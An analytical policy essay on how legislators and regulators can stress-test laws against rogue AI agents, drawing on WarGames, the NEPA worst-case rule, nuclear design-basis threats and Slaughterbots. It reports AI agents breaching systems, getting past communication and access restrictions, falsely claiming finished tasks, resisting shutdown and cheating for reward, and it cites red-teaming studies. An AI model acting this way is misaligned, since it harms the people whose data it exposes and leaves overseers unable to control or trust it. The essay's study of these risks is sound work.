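Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). On 6 October, Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI should have told the people affected even when it had only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public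 glare* (2026). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents.

Much of the anger was about the delay. The agent got into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later, and took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed it the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

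The parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all the recommendations of a separate review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says these include compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the people using an agent did not intend. The government also plans a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that until one exists they can decide whether to tell anyone.

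A reporting duty would help less than it seems if the deadline runs from when the company discovers the breach. The government has not said how long companies will have. With a three-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, which would have saved 26 of the 83 days. The other 57 would still have passed, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors inside the company might have shortened those 57 days if they had known where to look among what OpenAI described as billions of runs.

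OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the Medicare breach, which Albanese described as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Despite the headline, the government has only undertaken to consider criminal penalties for serious misconduct, including an offence of "failure to prevent". Such offences generally punish an organisation for not stopping a wrong, so the prosecutor need not prove that anyone in charge wanted it to happen. Companies that report promptly would receive some protection.

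Australian officials found gaps in the law, but not quite the ones in the hypotheticals. The defendant admitted what had happened, but there was no duty to disclose it and perhaps no offence that fitted a company whose staff had been careless about what an agent might do.

The same reforms would do little about the example agent. Its founder will not report anything, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what strangers do with it. A failure-to-prevent offence requires someone who could have prevented the harm and whom the police can find. OpenAI expects that other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has an interest in the rules for its competitors, but if its forecast is right, future cases will less often have a known developer.

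### Agents that fail through incompetence

Real agents are often less competent than the hypothetical worst-case ones. Anthropic's vending-machine agent, which lost money, is the closest real counterpart to an agent with a broad profit goal. Gardhouse and colleagues report that when someone told it that it was a program and could not deliver goods in person, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team as if there were an emergency. It did substantially better in a later trial in Anthropic's own offices, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. But the version at the Wall Street Journal gave away a games console and ordered live fish for the machine after customers learned that they could talk it into things.

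An agent like this would be bad at fraud. Buyers who had lost 5,000 dollars in deposits might persuade it to refund them, and a stranger might persuade it to send its whole balance elsewhere. The stress test's assumption that the example agent can keep the money it takes should be graded separately.

*Agents of Chaos* studied such weaknesses more systematically, in an experiment under way in February 2026. The researchers set up six agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, a memory that lasted between conversations, an email account and access to a chat server. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave, for example by impersonating an owner or planting misleading instructions.

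The study presents eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, wasted computing resources in endless loops, and passed unsafe practices on to each other. One agent tried to protect a secret by disabling its own email program, because it had no tool for deleting a message. Several reported that they had finished a job when they had not. The study also describes attempts that failed, including a request for help forging emails, which an agent refused.

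One clear example from a study designed like this is enough to show that a weakness exists, but the study can't show how common the weakness is because the researchers were looking for failures and chose which ones to write up.

The agents were also much less independent than the example agent has to be. They needed a lot of human help to get started and rarely used the scheduling features that let them work unprompted. Even when told to act autonomously, they tended to ask for detailed instructions. Faults in the software explain part of this. Five months later, OpenAI's agents pursued a goal for days without prompting, though they used a more persistent model and a very large amount of computing power. The dependence observed in the study was therefore specific to its models and set-up, and a stress tester should not count on it.

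Incompetent agents raise their own legal questions, even without a hidden founder or a wallet. If a stranger talks an agent into revealing its owner's private messages, the owner is the victim and the stranger is the obvious defendant. If the messages also expose a third person, that person may have a claim against the owner for using an agent that anyone could command. If an agent falsely reports having deleted something, that affects what its owner knows, and therefore what a court can hold against the owner.

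Incompetent agents can also do harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they had misunderstood how the scorer worked, and they sometimes got in each other's way. Mythos 5 considered early on that publishing its malicious software would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then convinced itself that the scene was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Threatening that agent with a fine would have been useless, because if it thought the whole internet was part of an exercise, it would presumably have thought the same about the fine.

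## Have worst-case scenarios led to good rules before?

Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for an exercise. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a military computer makes the opposite mistake. A teenager, David Lightman, dials into it, thinking he has found a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. Simulated Soviet missiles appear on the screens of the American air-defence command, and the officers believe they are real. The computer cannot tell the game from a real war, so it tries to launch real missiles in response.

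A president saw the film, and people still credit it with two sets of American rules about computers. Other imagined disasters have entered the law more formally, through rules that require someone to describe a severe case and plan for it. Some of these rules have worked much better than others.

### A film, a directive and a crime bill

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the weekend it came out, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it for a week and, according to Kaplan (2016), reported that "the problem is much worse than you think". Officials then wrote memos and studies for 15 months, until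 Reagan signed a classified directive called NSDD-145. It put the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, in charge of protecting the nation's information systems.

Reagan asked whether the film's scenario was possible, which is the first step of a stress test, and he asked someone who could check. The plot had some basis in fact. According to FindLaw, officers who wanted to work from home at weekends had left military computers open to anyone with the right telephone number.

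But the film was not the only cause of the directive. Scientists had worried about such break-ins since the first days of the ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, and American intelligence was already using similar weaknesses against Russia and China. According to an internal NSA memo, available through EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, the agency "engineered" the directive and took responsibility away from the National Bureau of Standards. The film doesn't suggest which agency should be in charge. Most likely, it got the president's attention, and the NSA, which already knew what it wanted, made use of that.

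Members of Congress objected to that part of the directive because it gave an intelligence agency so much power over civilian computers, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 limited the NSA to military computers, according to BRG's *Nervous System*.

New America also credits the film with the anti-hacking law that became the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. There is good evidence that the film influenced Congress. Members watched clips at their hearings, and Throwbacks reports that they called the film's picture of automatic dialling realistic. The evidence that the film caused the law is weaker. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a computer-crime bill in September 1982, more than eight months before the film came out. Congress also had real hackers to worry about by late 1983. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Attacks on computers*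 describes hearings about the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who broke into computers, and mentions six House bills on computer crime in that session. Congress would probably have passed a law without the film, though perhaps later.

### Where the hacking law went wrong

The first version of the law, passed in 1984, mainly protected national-security secrets, financial records and government computers. Congress rewrote it in 1986 and kept extending it until it covered practically every computer connected to the internet. It punishes people who access a computer "without authorization", like the boy in the film, and people who have permission to use a computer but "exceed authorized access".

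The second phrase caused most of the trouble, but prosecutors also stretched the first. In 2008 they won misdemeanour convictions against Lori Drew for using a false profile on the social network MySpace, in a hoax that preceded a girl's suicide. They argued that she had broken the site's terms of service. A judge threw the convictions out the next year, partly because this reading would have made an enormous number of ordinary users criminals.

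The Supreme Court narrowed the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for about 5,000 dollars. He was entitled to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, not when they look at permitted information for a bad reason. The majority observed that, on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer could be a criminal. The Court did not decide whether a written policy is enough to put a file off limits or a technical barrier is needed.

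The people who drafted an early bill had already thought of this employee, and tried to exempt someone who played video games on a company's computer or used it to help a child with homework. Congress still passed wording that courts disagreed about for decades.

*WarGames* helped show that a stranger could break into a computer system and that the law should cover this. But Lightman was plainly an intruder, so the film couldn't show whether the law's wording was too broad. Testing that required applying the statute to harmless people as well. Likewise, a rule that stops the example agent's deposit fraud should also be tested on an honest agent that delivers late.

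### A worst case without limits

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they approve a major project. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a rule for cases where an agency lacked important information about the harm a project might do. The agency had to obtain the information if it was essential and the cost was not exorbitant. If it couldn't, and still wanted to go ahead, it had to include "a worst case analysis" in the statement and say how probable the worst case was.

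The rule was sensible because, without it, an agency could ignore a harm it knew little about. In one early case, the Army Corps of Engineers wanted to let private companies build an oil port for supertankers in Galveston Bay, a nursery for much of the fish that Texas sold. Environmental groups argued that the Corps had to work out what would happen if a tanker lost its whole cargo in the bay, and in 1983 a federal appeals court agreed.

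By 1985 the Council wanted to drop the requirement. It gave several reasons in the Federal Register (1985):

- The inquiry had no limit, because anyone could make the worst case worse by adding another variable.
- There was no accepted method. Paul Slovic, a leading researcher on how people perceive risk, wrote that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".
- Agencies spent a lot of time and money, under pressure from lawsuits, on analyses that decision-makers didn't find useful.
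- Courts had ordered agencies to analyse harms that the agencies thought had no scientific support. In one case, the Bureau of Land Management had to assume that a herbicide caused cancer, although it said that this would be pure guesswork.

The objection about limits applies to an imagined AI agent. If the fraud statute works against the example agent, a critic can suppose that the agent also bribes a bank clerk, and if the statute still works, that it bribes the judge. Setting the agent's five components before applying any rule to it prevents the critic from strengthening the agent this way.

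In 1983 the Council had proposed a simpler fix, which would have let an agency skip the analysis when the probability of harm fell below a threshold. It withdrew the idea after objections. The worst-case rule applied only where information was missing, and an agency that knows little about a harm often cannot say how probable it is.

The final version, in the Federal Register (1986), replaced the worst-case analysis with four duties. An agency had to state that information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence (including responsible opposing views), and evaluate the likely effects by methods that scientists generally accept. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible evidence supported them. They no longer had to say how probable the harm was, though the Council encouraged them to do so when they had fairly reliable data.

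### Did the rule fail, or did it work too well?

The appeals court for the western states kept requiring worst-case analyses after 1986 because it considered them part of the Act itself. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in 1989 with *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a case about a ski resort in Washington State that might harm a herd of mule deer. The Court held that the Act had never required a worst-case analysis, and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to change its rule. It added that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so once the Forest Service had properly studied the deer, it could have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost.

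A law-journal note, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, argues that the rule was dropped because it was effective. Agencies disliked admitting that a ski resort might kill half of a herd of 30,000 deer, and opponents of their projects kept winning in court. This is a plausible account of who complained, since 68 of the 161 responses to the Council's first notice came from business and industry and 33 from public interest groups. But it doesn't answer Slovic's criticism that the rule lacked a method, because a rule can also help opponents win in court when nobody knows how to comply with it.

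The note's best evidence is an accident. On 24 March 1989, five weeks before the judgment, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil, which overwhelmed the existing plan for dealing with spills. Exxon said that about nine thousand tankers had passed through safely before. If each passage carried a 1-in-9,000 chance of such a spill, the chance of at least one in 9,000 passages would be

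1 − (1 − 1/9,000)^9,000 ≈ 63%.

A single accident gives only a rough estimate of the risk, but it was clearly a mistake to treat the spill as too remote to plan for. It is less clear that the old rule would have helped, since an agency could have described the spill accurately in its impact statement and still bought no extra boats to contain it.

Congress wrote a better rule the following year in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act requires tanker owners to have a plan for responding, as far as practicable, to a "worst case discharge", which it defines for a ship as the loss of its entire cargo in bad weather. This scenario is almost the same as the one in Galveston Bay, but the Act specifies how bad the worst case is and requires the plan to name the people and equipment that would deal with it.

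In *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, Weiss doubted that the 1986 replacement would change much unless agencies also changed how they wrote their statements. In January 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed the removal of every version of its rules under the Act, including the 1986 replacement. The Council's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking* traces the decision to a January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing American Energy*, and the reason had little to do with worst cases.

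### The attacker that a nuclear plant must defeat

Nuclear regulators had to decide early on which worst cases a plant must be built to withstand. In the 1960s, an objector to the Turkey Point plant in Florida wanted its builders to prepare for an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission responded with a rule that plants need not withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, since defending against one is the armed forces' job. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

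Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines the attackers that plants do have to defeat in a rule called the design basis threat. The version adopted in 2007 describes well-trained people who are willing to kill and to die, know which equipment to destroy, and may attack in several groups from several directions. They may carry automatic weapons and explosives, have help from an employee, bring a bomb by land or water, and attack the plant's computers. The public rule doesn't give the number of attackers or the exact weapons. The NRC shares these details only with plant operators, so that real attackers can't plan to exceed what the guards are prepared for.

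The NRC then tests the guards in force-on-force exercises. A trained team attacks the plant with simulated weapons and tries to reach a "target set", a group of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core. Since 2005, a statute has required an exercise at each plant at least every three years. If the attackers succeed, the operator has to correct the weakness. The exercises are somewhat artificial, because the guards know well in advance when the attack will come. No terrorist group has assaulted an American reactor in this way, so nobody can say how well the guards would do against a real attack.

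Setting the limits involves two easily confused questions. Threat analysts study what terrorists have done and could do. The commissioners then decide how much of this a private company's guards can reasonably be expected to defeat, and leave the rest to the police and the military. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the process in 2006 and found the analysts' method generally sound. But the analysts had shown the nuclear industry a draft and then removed some weapons it objected to, which made it look as though they had removed them because defending against them would be expensive.

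Considering cost is legitimate, but if it influences the description of the attacker, readers will think the analysts consider the omitted weapons unlikely. It would be more honest to describe the full threat first and then state which part the plant doesn't have to handle.

The fiercest dispute was about aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a citizens' group proposed surrounding reactors with steel beams and cables to break up incoming planes. The NRC left aircraft out of the design basis threat, so plants did not have to defend themselves against an attack from the air. It relied on airport security and the military to prevent one, but still required plants to prepare to limit the damage from fires and explosions. A federal appeals court accepted this approach in 2009. That same year, the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner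 hitting them.

The NRC also revised its hypothetical attacker in response to real events. In February 1993, a man drove a car through the gate of the Three Mile Island plant and into a building, and terrorists set off a van bomb under the World Trade Center. In 1994, the NRC added a vehicle bomb to the scenario.

### Slaughterbots

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made the film *Slaughterbots* (2017) and showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. In it, which runs for about seven minutes, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. The film ends with an appeal for a ban on autonomous weapons.

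Paul Scharre, a former soldier who studies military technology, answered it in an article that CNAS (2017), his research institute, summarised. He called the film "very much science fiction", although he accepted that the basic technology existed. As Mind Matters (2018) quotes him, he disputed four assumptions:

- that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- that there is no effective defence against them;
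- that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

He also argued that terrorists could already get the basic technology, so a treaty would not keep it from them.

This is a good way to criticise a scenario that needs all four assumptions to be true. If they were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But they are not independent. If governments made millions of these drones, terrorists could steal or buy some more easily, and one person might then be able to launch an attack that used to take a large group.

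Russell and three colleagues made much the same point in January 2018, in *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"*. Their main argument was that one person could release a very large number of autonomous drones, whereas killing many people with rifles takes many soldiers, because someone has to aim each rifle. They agreed that a treaty could not make the components disappear, but argued that it could stop companies from mass-producing the finished weapon, as the chemical weapons treaty does for nerve gas, and that terrorists with only home-made drones would be much less dangerous. They also doubted that the defences Scharre had in mind would work against a swarm.

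Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. Ukraine produced more than a million small attack drones in 2024 during its war with Russia, which shows that governments will make cheap drones in huge numbers. But these were battlefield weapons, and human pilots steered most of them. Both armies have stopped many drones with radio jamming and nets, which supports Scharre's argument about defences. However, jamming also gives drone makers a reason to build drones that find their own targets. The General Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but by the end of 2025 governments had not agreed on a binding treaty.

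The film's drones are too vaguely specified for a stress test. It leaves out how far they fly, how they find their victims in a city, and whether a closed window would stop them. Its makers wanted people to support a ban, and vivid deaths served that purpose better than technical detail. Vividness can also lead to probability neglect, in which people react to how terrible a harm is and overlook how likely it is. Scharre's four assumptions are a better starting point for a regulator than the film, because each one suggests a measure. If the weak point is defence, for example, a government can buy and test defences without waiting for a treaty.

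### Scenarios that developers write

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes scenario-writing a regular duty. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. CSET explains that these developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks the model might pose.

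The Code requires developers to write scenarios showing how each systemic risk they identify could occur in real conditions. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be appropriate, but the Code sets no minimum. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the scenarios are meant to inform the later steps of the assessment. A developer that takes this seriously would use its scenarios to choose its tests. If its loss-of-control scenario had a model renting a server and copying itself there, the developer would test whether the model could do that.

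Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that loss of control also appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in a bill before the United States Senate. The term is broad, so its definition matters. In the Code, it means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The example agent might meet this definition even though it commits only small frauds, but a developer would probably write about something more dramatic.

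There is little public evidence about how developers have carried out the duty. METR offers a template for a company's safety framework, with adaptable sample scenarios. The template shows that compliance is possible, but a company could easily copy a scenario and change the name of the model. Developers report their assessments to the European Commission's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full, so outsiders generally cannot tell a careful scenario from a copied one.

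Someone at the AI Office could use the incidents of 2026 to check whether the loss-of-control scenarios that OpenAI and Anthropic had written by June included agents that set up an unauthorised message board, or an agent that mistook the real internet for a simulation. A company that missed one would not necessarily have been careless, since nobody can foresee everything, but if every company had missed both, that would be a good reason to let outsiders write some of the scenarios.

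The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models, not the systems people build from them, so the example agent's founder has no duty to write anything. The developer of the open-weight model might have one, if the model is capable enough and the developer has signed the Code.

### What the useful scenarios had

The cases differ mainly in who decided how bad the worst case was and who checked the response to it.

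| Scenario | Who set its limits | Who checks the response |
|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Screenwriters | A general, once |
| Environmental worst case, 1978 | Nobody | Judges, one lawsuit at a time |
| Tanker spill, 1990 | Congress | The Coast Guard, which reviews the plans |
| Design basis threat | The NRC | Mock attackers, at least every three years |
| *Slaughterbots* | Campaigners | Nobody |
| EU systemic risk scenarios | Each developer | The AI Office, mostly on paper |

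The tanker spill and the design basis threat were the most useful scenarios for making rules. In both, a public body stated the limits in advance, and a particular company had to act on the result. An operator can train guards for a stated number of attackers, but not for an unspecified worst case. The limits didn't have to be exactly right, because a plant that can defeat a team of a certain size is probably safer against a slightly larger one too.

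*WarGames* was useful in another way, because it prompted a powerful person to ask a factual question that specialists could already answer. A scenario can do this even without limits or a method, as long as somebody checks the facts before writing a rule. But the history of the hacking law shows that such a scenario is a poor guide to what the rule should say.

A financial regulator could use the nuclear method against the deposit fraud. It might require every payment firm to withstand an agent that has up to 20 copies, a wallet, a company with a paid nominee and the ability to hire couriers, but no accomplice inside the firm. Testers would then run such an agent, with the regulator's permission, to see whether it could open an account and withdraw deposits for goods that don't exist. They would also run an honest agent to see whether the firm turned away legitimate customers.

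The firms would lobby for a weaker agent, as the nuclear industry did. The regulator could limit the damage by publishing what it had left out and naming who was responsible for that part. It would also need to revise the agent after real incidents. A description written in June 2026 would probably have given the 20 copies one founder and one wallet. METR's report in August would have been a reason to add agents with different owners that find each other and cooperate.

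## How can these scenarios mislead, and can the errors be corrected?

Adding agents with different owners that find each other and cooperate would make the regulator's test more lifelike. This would also make the exact attack in the test less likely, because fewer possible events fit a description with more conditions. People often mistakenly find the longer description more believable.

### Why detail persuades

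The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda as a single, outspoken 31-year-old who had cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most (85%) chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

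Professional forecasters made the same mistake about politics. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

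The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, and the components of a worst-case agent can provide reasons for one another in the same way. The agent can pay for servers because it has a wallet, and it can survive the police finding one copy because it has servers. Each added component makes the story more coherent but less probable.

Suppose that each of the example agent's five components has a 70% chance of working. If the components are independent, the chance that all five work is

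0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

Someone who finds each item on the list likely may conclude that an agent matching all of them is also likely, but the odds are about five to one against it.

But the components probably aren't independent, since a better open-weight model would help with several of them at once. Suppose there is a 60% chance that such a model exists, in which case each component works with probability 95%, and that otherwise each works with probability 32.5%. Each component still has a 70% chance overall, because 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.7. The chance that all five work is now

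0.6 × 0.95⁵ + 0.4 × 0.325⁵ ≈ 47%.

If the components always worked or failed together, the chance that all five work would be 70%. That is the maximum, because a combination is never more likely than its least likely part. The chance could also be lower than 17% if the components interfere with each other. For example, registering a company might make it harder for a founder to stay hidden. Simply multiplying the five figures may therefore produce as large an error as not multiplying them.

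The best reply to this objection is that a stress test rarely needs every trait of the hypothetical agent. The finding about the fraud statute depended on two conditions, that nobody can identify the founder and that nobody can reach the money. If each has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance of both is 49%. A tester can therefore reduce the problem by stating the shortest list of conditions that produces the finding.

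The wording of a question also affects the answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When the question was how many men out of 100, 25% made that mistake. A tester who consults experts could likewise ask how many of 1,000 new agents will hold money, and how many will both hold money and run a company.

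### Vivid harm

Vivid stories like *Slaughterbots* can also make people overlook how unlikely a harm is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein blamed strong emotions for this error. In one experiment he discussed, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk. The median answers were as follows.

| Risk | 1% chance | 99% chance |
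|---|---|---|
| Losing 20 dollars | 1 dollar | 18 dollars |
| A painful electric shock | 7 dollars | 10 dollars |

The amount participants would pay to avoid losing money roughly followed the probability of the loss, but the amount they would pay to avoid an electric shock hardly changed with its probability. A legislature that thought about rogue agents the way participants thought about the shock would spend nearly as much on a remote risk as on a near certainty.

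However, ignoring frightening scenarios leads to a different error. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. An official who relied only on past incidents would have had no reason to prepare for July 2026, when hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together. Sunstein's objection is therefore a reason to estimate a scenario's probability, as the old environmental worst-case rule also required, rather than to stop writing scenarios.

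Holmes remarked that a lawyer doesn't mention his client's white hat because it makes no difference to the legal outcome, and the same reasoning applies to details about victims. If the statute treats every buyer's money alike, mentioning that one buyer was a widow saving for a wheelchair only makes it harder to judge how common such frauds are.

### Do catastrophes distract from present harms?

In a 2017 article, the law professor Ryan Calo warned that "disproportionate attention" to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from "more immediate harms". Haney quotes him and replies that the threat from artificial general intelligence is immediate. Haney expects such a system to improve its own software faster than any human could, and he points out that deep reinforcement learning can already control missiles and aircraft.

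He then claims that everyone with internet access has potential access to the world's most sophisticated weapons control systems, because the software is open source. This doesn't follow, because downloading a training program doesn't give anyone a missile. Haney is more convincing about Calo's forecast. Calo saw nothing in machine learning to suggest that people would soon model even the intelligence of mammals. That view is harder to accept now that agents can complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

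But Calo's concern about distraction doesn't depend on his forecast. A parliamentary committee that spends a year on rogue superintelligence has less time for software that wrongly rejects job applicants, even if superintelligence is close.

Whether attention to existential risks from AI reduces attention to present harms is partly an empirical question. In survey experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against one form of the objection. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee that spends hearing time on one risk has less time for others.

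The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it. They argue that policies designed for a sudden superintelligence can themselves do harm. Restricting powerful models to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave society more exposed if one of those companies failed. They prefer to build resilience, often through defences outside the AI model, such as filters that catch phishing emails whether a person or an AI wrote them.

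This objection is serious for an exercise in which agents seize factories around the world, but much weaker for the deposit fraud, which requires neither superintelligence nor a sudden change in the economy. A payment firm that holds deposits until the goods arrive also protects buyers from human fraudsters, so a legislature that works on this remedy is addressing a present harm too.

One way to tell which scenarios are distracting is to ask whether the remedy would be worth having even if no rogue agent ever appeared. Backup power for hospitals would be, but a plan to explode nuclear weapons in space would not, so the plan's supporters need to show that a rogue agent is likely enough to justify it.

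### Does the agent have human motives?

Haney also discusses John McGinnis, a law professor who attributes much of the fear of AI to anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human qualities to nonhuman things. McGinnis says people imagine that an AI would share human malevolence and have a will of its own, but they needn't assume either. Haney replies that the argument "cuts both ways", because people measure intelligence on a human scale, from a village idiot to Einstein, and so may not realise how quickly an AI could pass from one to the other. This may be true, but it concerns how fast AI will improve, so McGinnis's point about motives remains unanswered.

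Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven legal and policy texts on AI agents with technical documentation from six developers, and found anthropomorphism in the official texts. One of their examples is the G7's code of conduct, which warns of "self-replicating" models. Osmond and Jego object that this treats a model like a biological virus. They say a model can only write a script, and files get copied only if a poorly secured computer runs it. They make a similar complaint about the UK's data protection regulator, which worries that an agent's purposes may be "too wide". If an agent reads personal data it doesn't need, they blame the developer who gave it access.

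Their attention to access is useful because a developer can comply with a rule about which accounts an agent may open, but can't do much with a rule against agents that want too much. Their objection to "self-replicating" is weaker. A computer virus is called self-replicating even though it also needs a computer to run it, and knowing that a script created 20 copies of an agent doesn't help the police officers who have to remove them.

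Osmond and Jego also say that an agent's purpose is strictly bound by its instructions and the tools its developer allows it to use. But OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on communication and internet access in July 2026. If Osmond and Jego blamed every such escape on badly built restrictions, no escape could count against their claim, and the claim would give a regulator no reason to trust the next set of restrictions. Even their proposed definition describes agents as "perceiving context" and "planning", which shows how hard such words are to avoid.

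A better reply to the charge of anthropomorphism is to treat words like "wants" as shorthand for behaviour. Saying that a model "resists" shutdown then means that it interferes with shutdown in a certain share of tests, as o3 did in Palisade Research's experiments. A tester can report this without deciding whether the model has any experiences. The distinction between behaviour and mental states may still matter to a court if an offence requires a guilty mind, but it doesn't matter to a payment firm that has to block the agent.

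This also makes it easier to spot a motive that has no evidence behind it. A scenario might have the example agent lie low for a year after a police raid because it is afraid, as a human criminal might. The agent's profit goal would lead it to do this only if waiting were more profitable than carrying on, and the writer would need evidence that such an agent can keep to a plan for a year. Having the agent take deposits for non-existent goods requires much less evidence, since real agents have already used forbidden methods to reach permitted goals.

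Thinking of the agent as human can also make a scenario too mild. A human fraudster may get tired, feel ashamed, or retire after making enough money. A program instructed to make as much money as possible has been given no amount at which to stop.

### Giving people ideas

Publishing a scenario could inspire someone to carry it out. The obvious example is ChaosGPT, which appeared in April 2023. Its anonymous creator used Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model work through a task step by step, and gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The agent did no known damage, but it searched the web for powerful weapons, found information about the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, posted threats on Twitter, and tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused.

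The goals resemble a film villain's, so imitation is a reasonable guess, though nobody has shown what the creator had read or watched. The case suggests that evil aims are easy to copy but that the ability to achieve them was missing. A scenario adds little danger if it supplies only an aim people already know from films, but it could add much more if it explains a working method.

Legal stress tests seldom require details of the agent's methods. To find out whether the buyers have anyone to sue, a lawyer has to know that the founder is hidden, but not which service was used. A test of a payment firm's identity checks does require such details, but the testers could share them only with the firm and the regulator, as the nuclear regulator does with details of its imagined attackers. Outside experts then couldn't tell whether the scenario is realistic.

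### Do stories about bad AI make AI worse?

Language models may also learn from the scenarios. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, including novels, news and research papers about AI systems that deceive people. A model that learns from this text that AI systems are deceptive might deceive people when they use it as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

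In early 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats to get a high reward. The model became somewhat more likely to cheat. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* gives two reasons to think the effect is small in practice. First, the researchers added the documents by fine-tuning, which gives them more influence than they would have within a vast collection of text. Second, even simple further training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the cheating. The AI Futures Project has a stake in the question, since it wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI systems that deceive their developers, but other researchers can test its second point.

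In a larger experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (the third) or well (the fourth).

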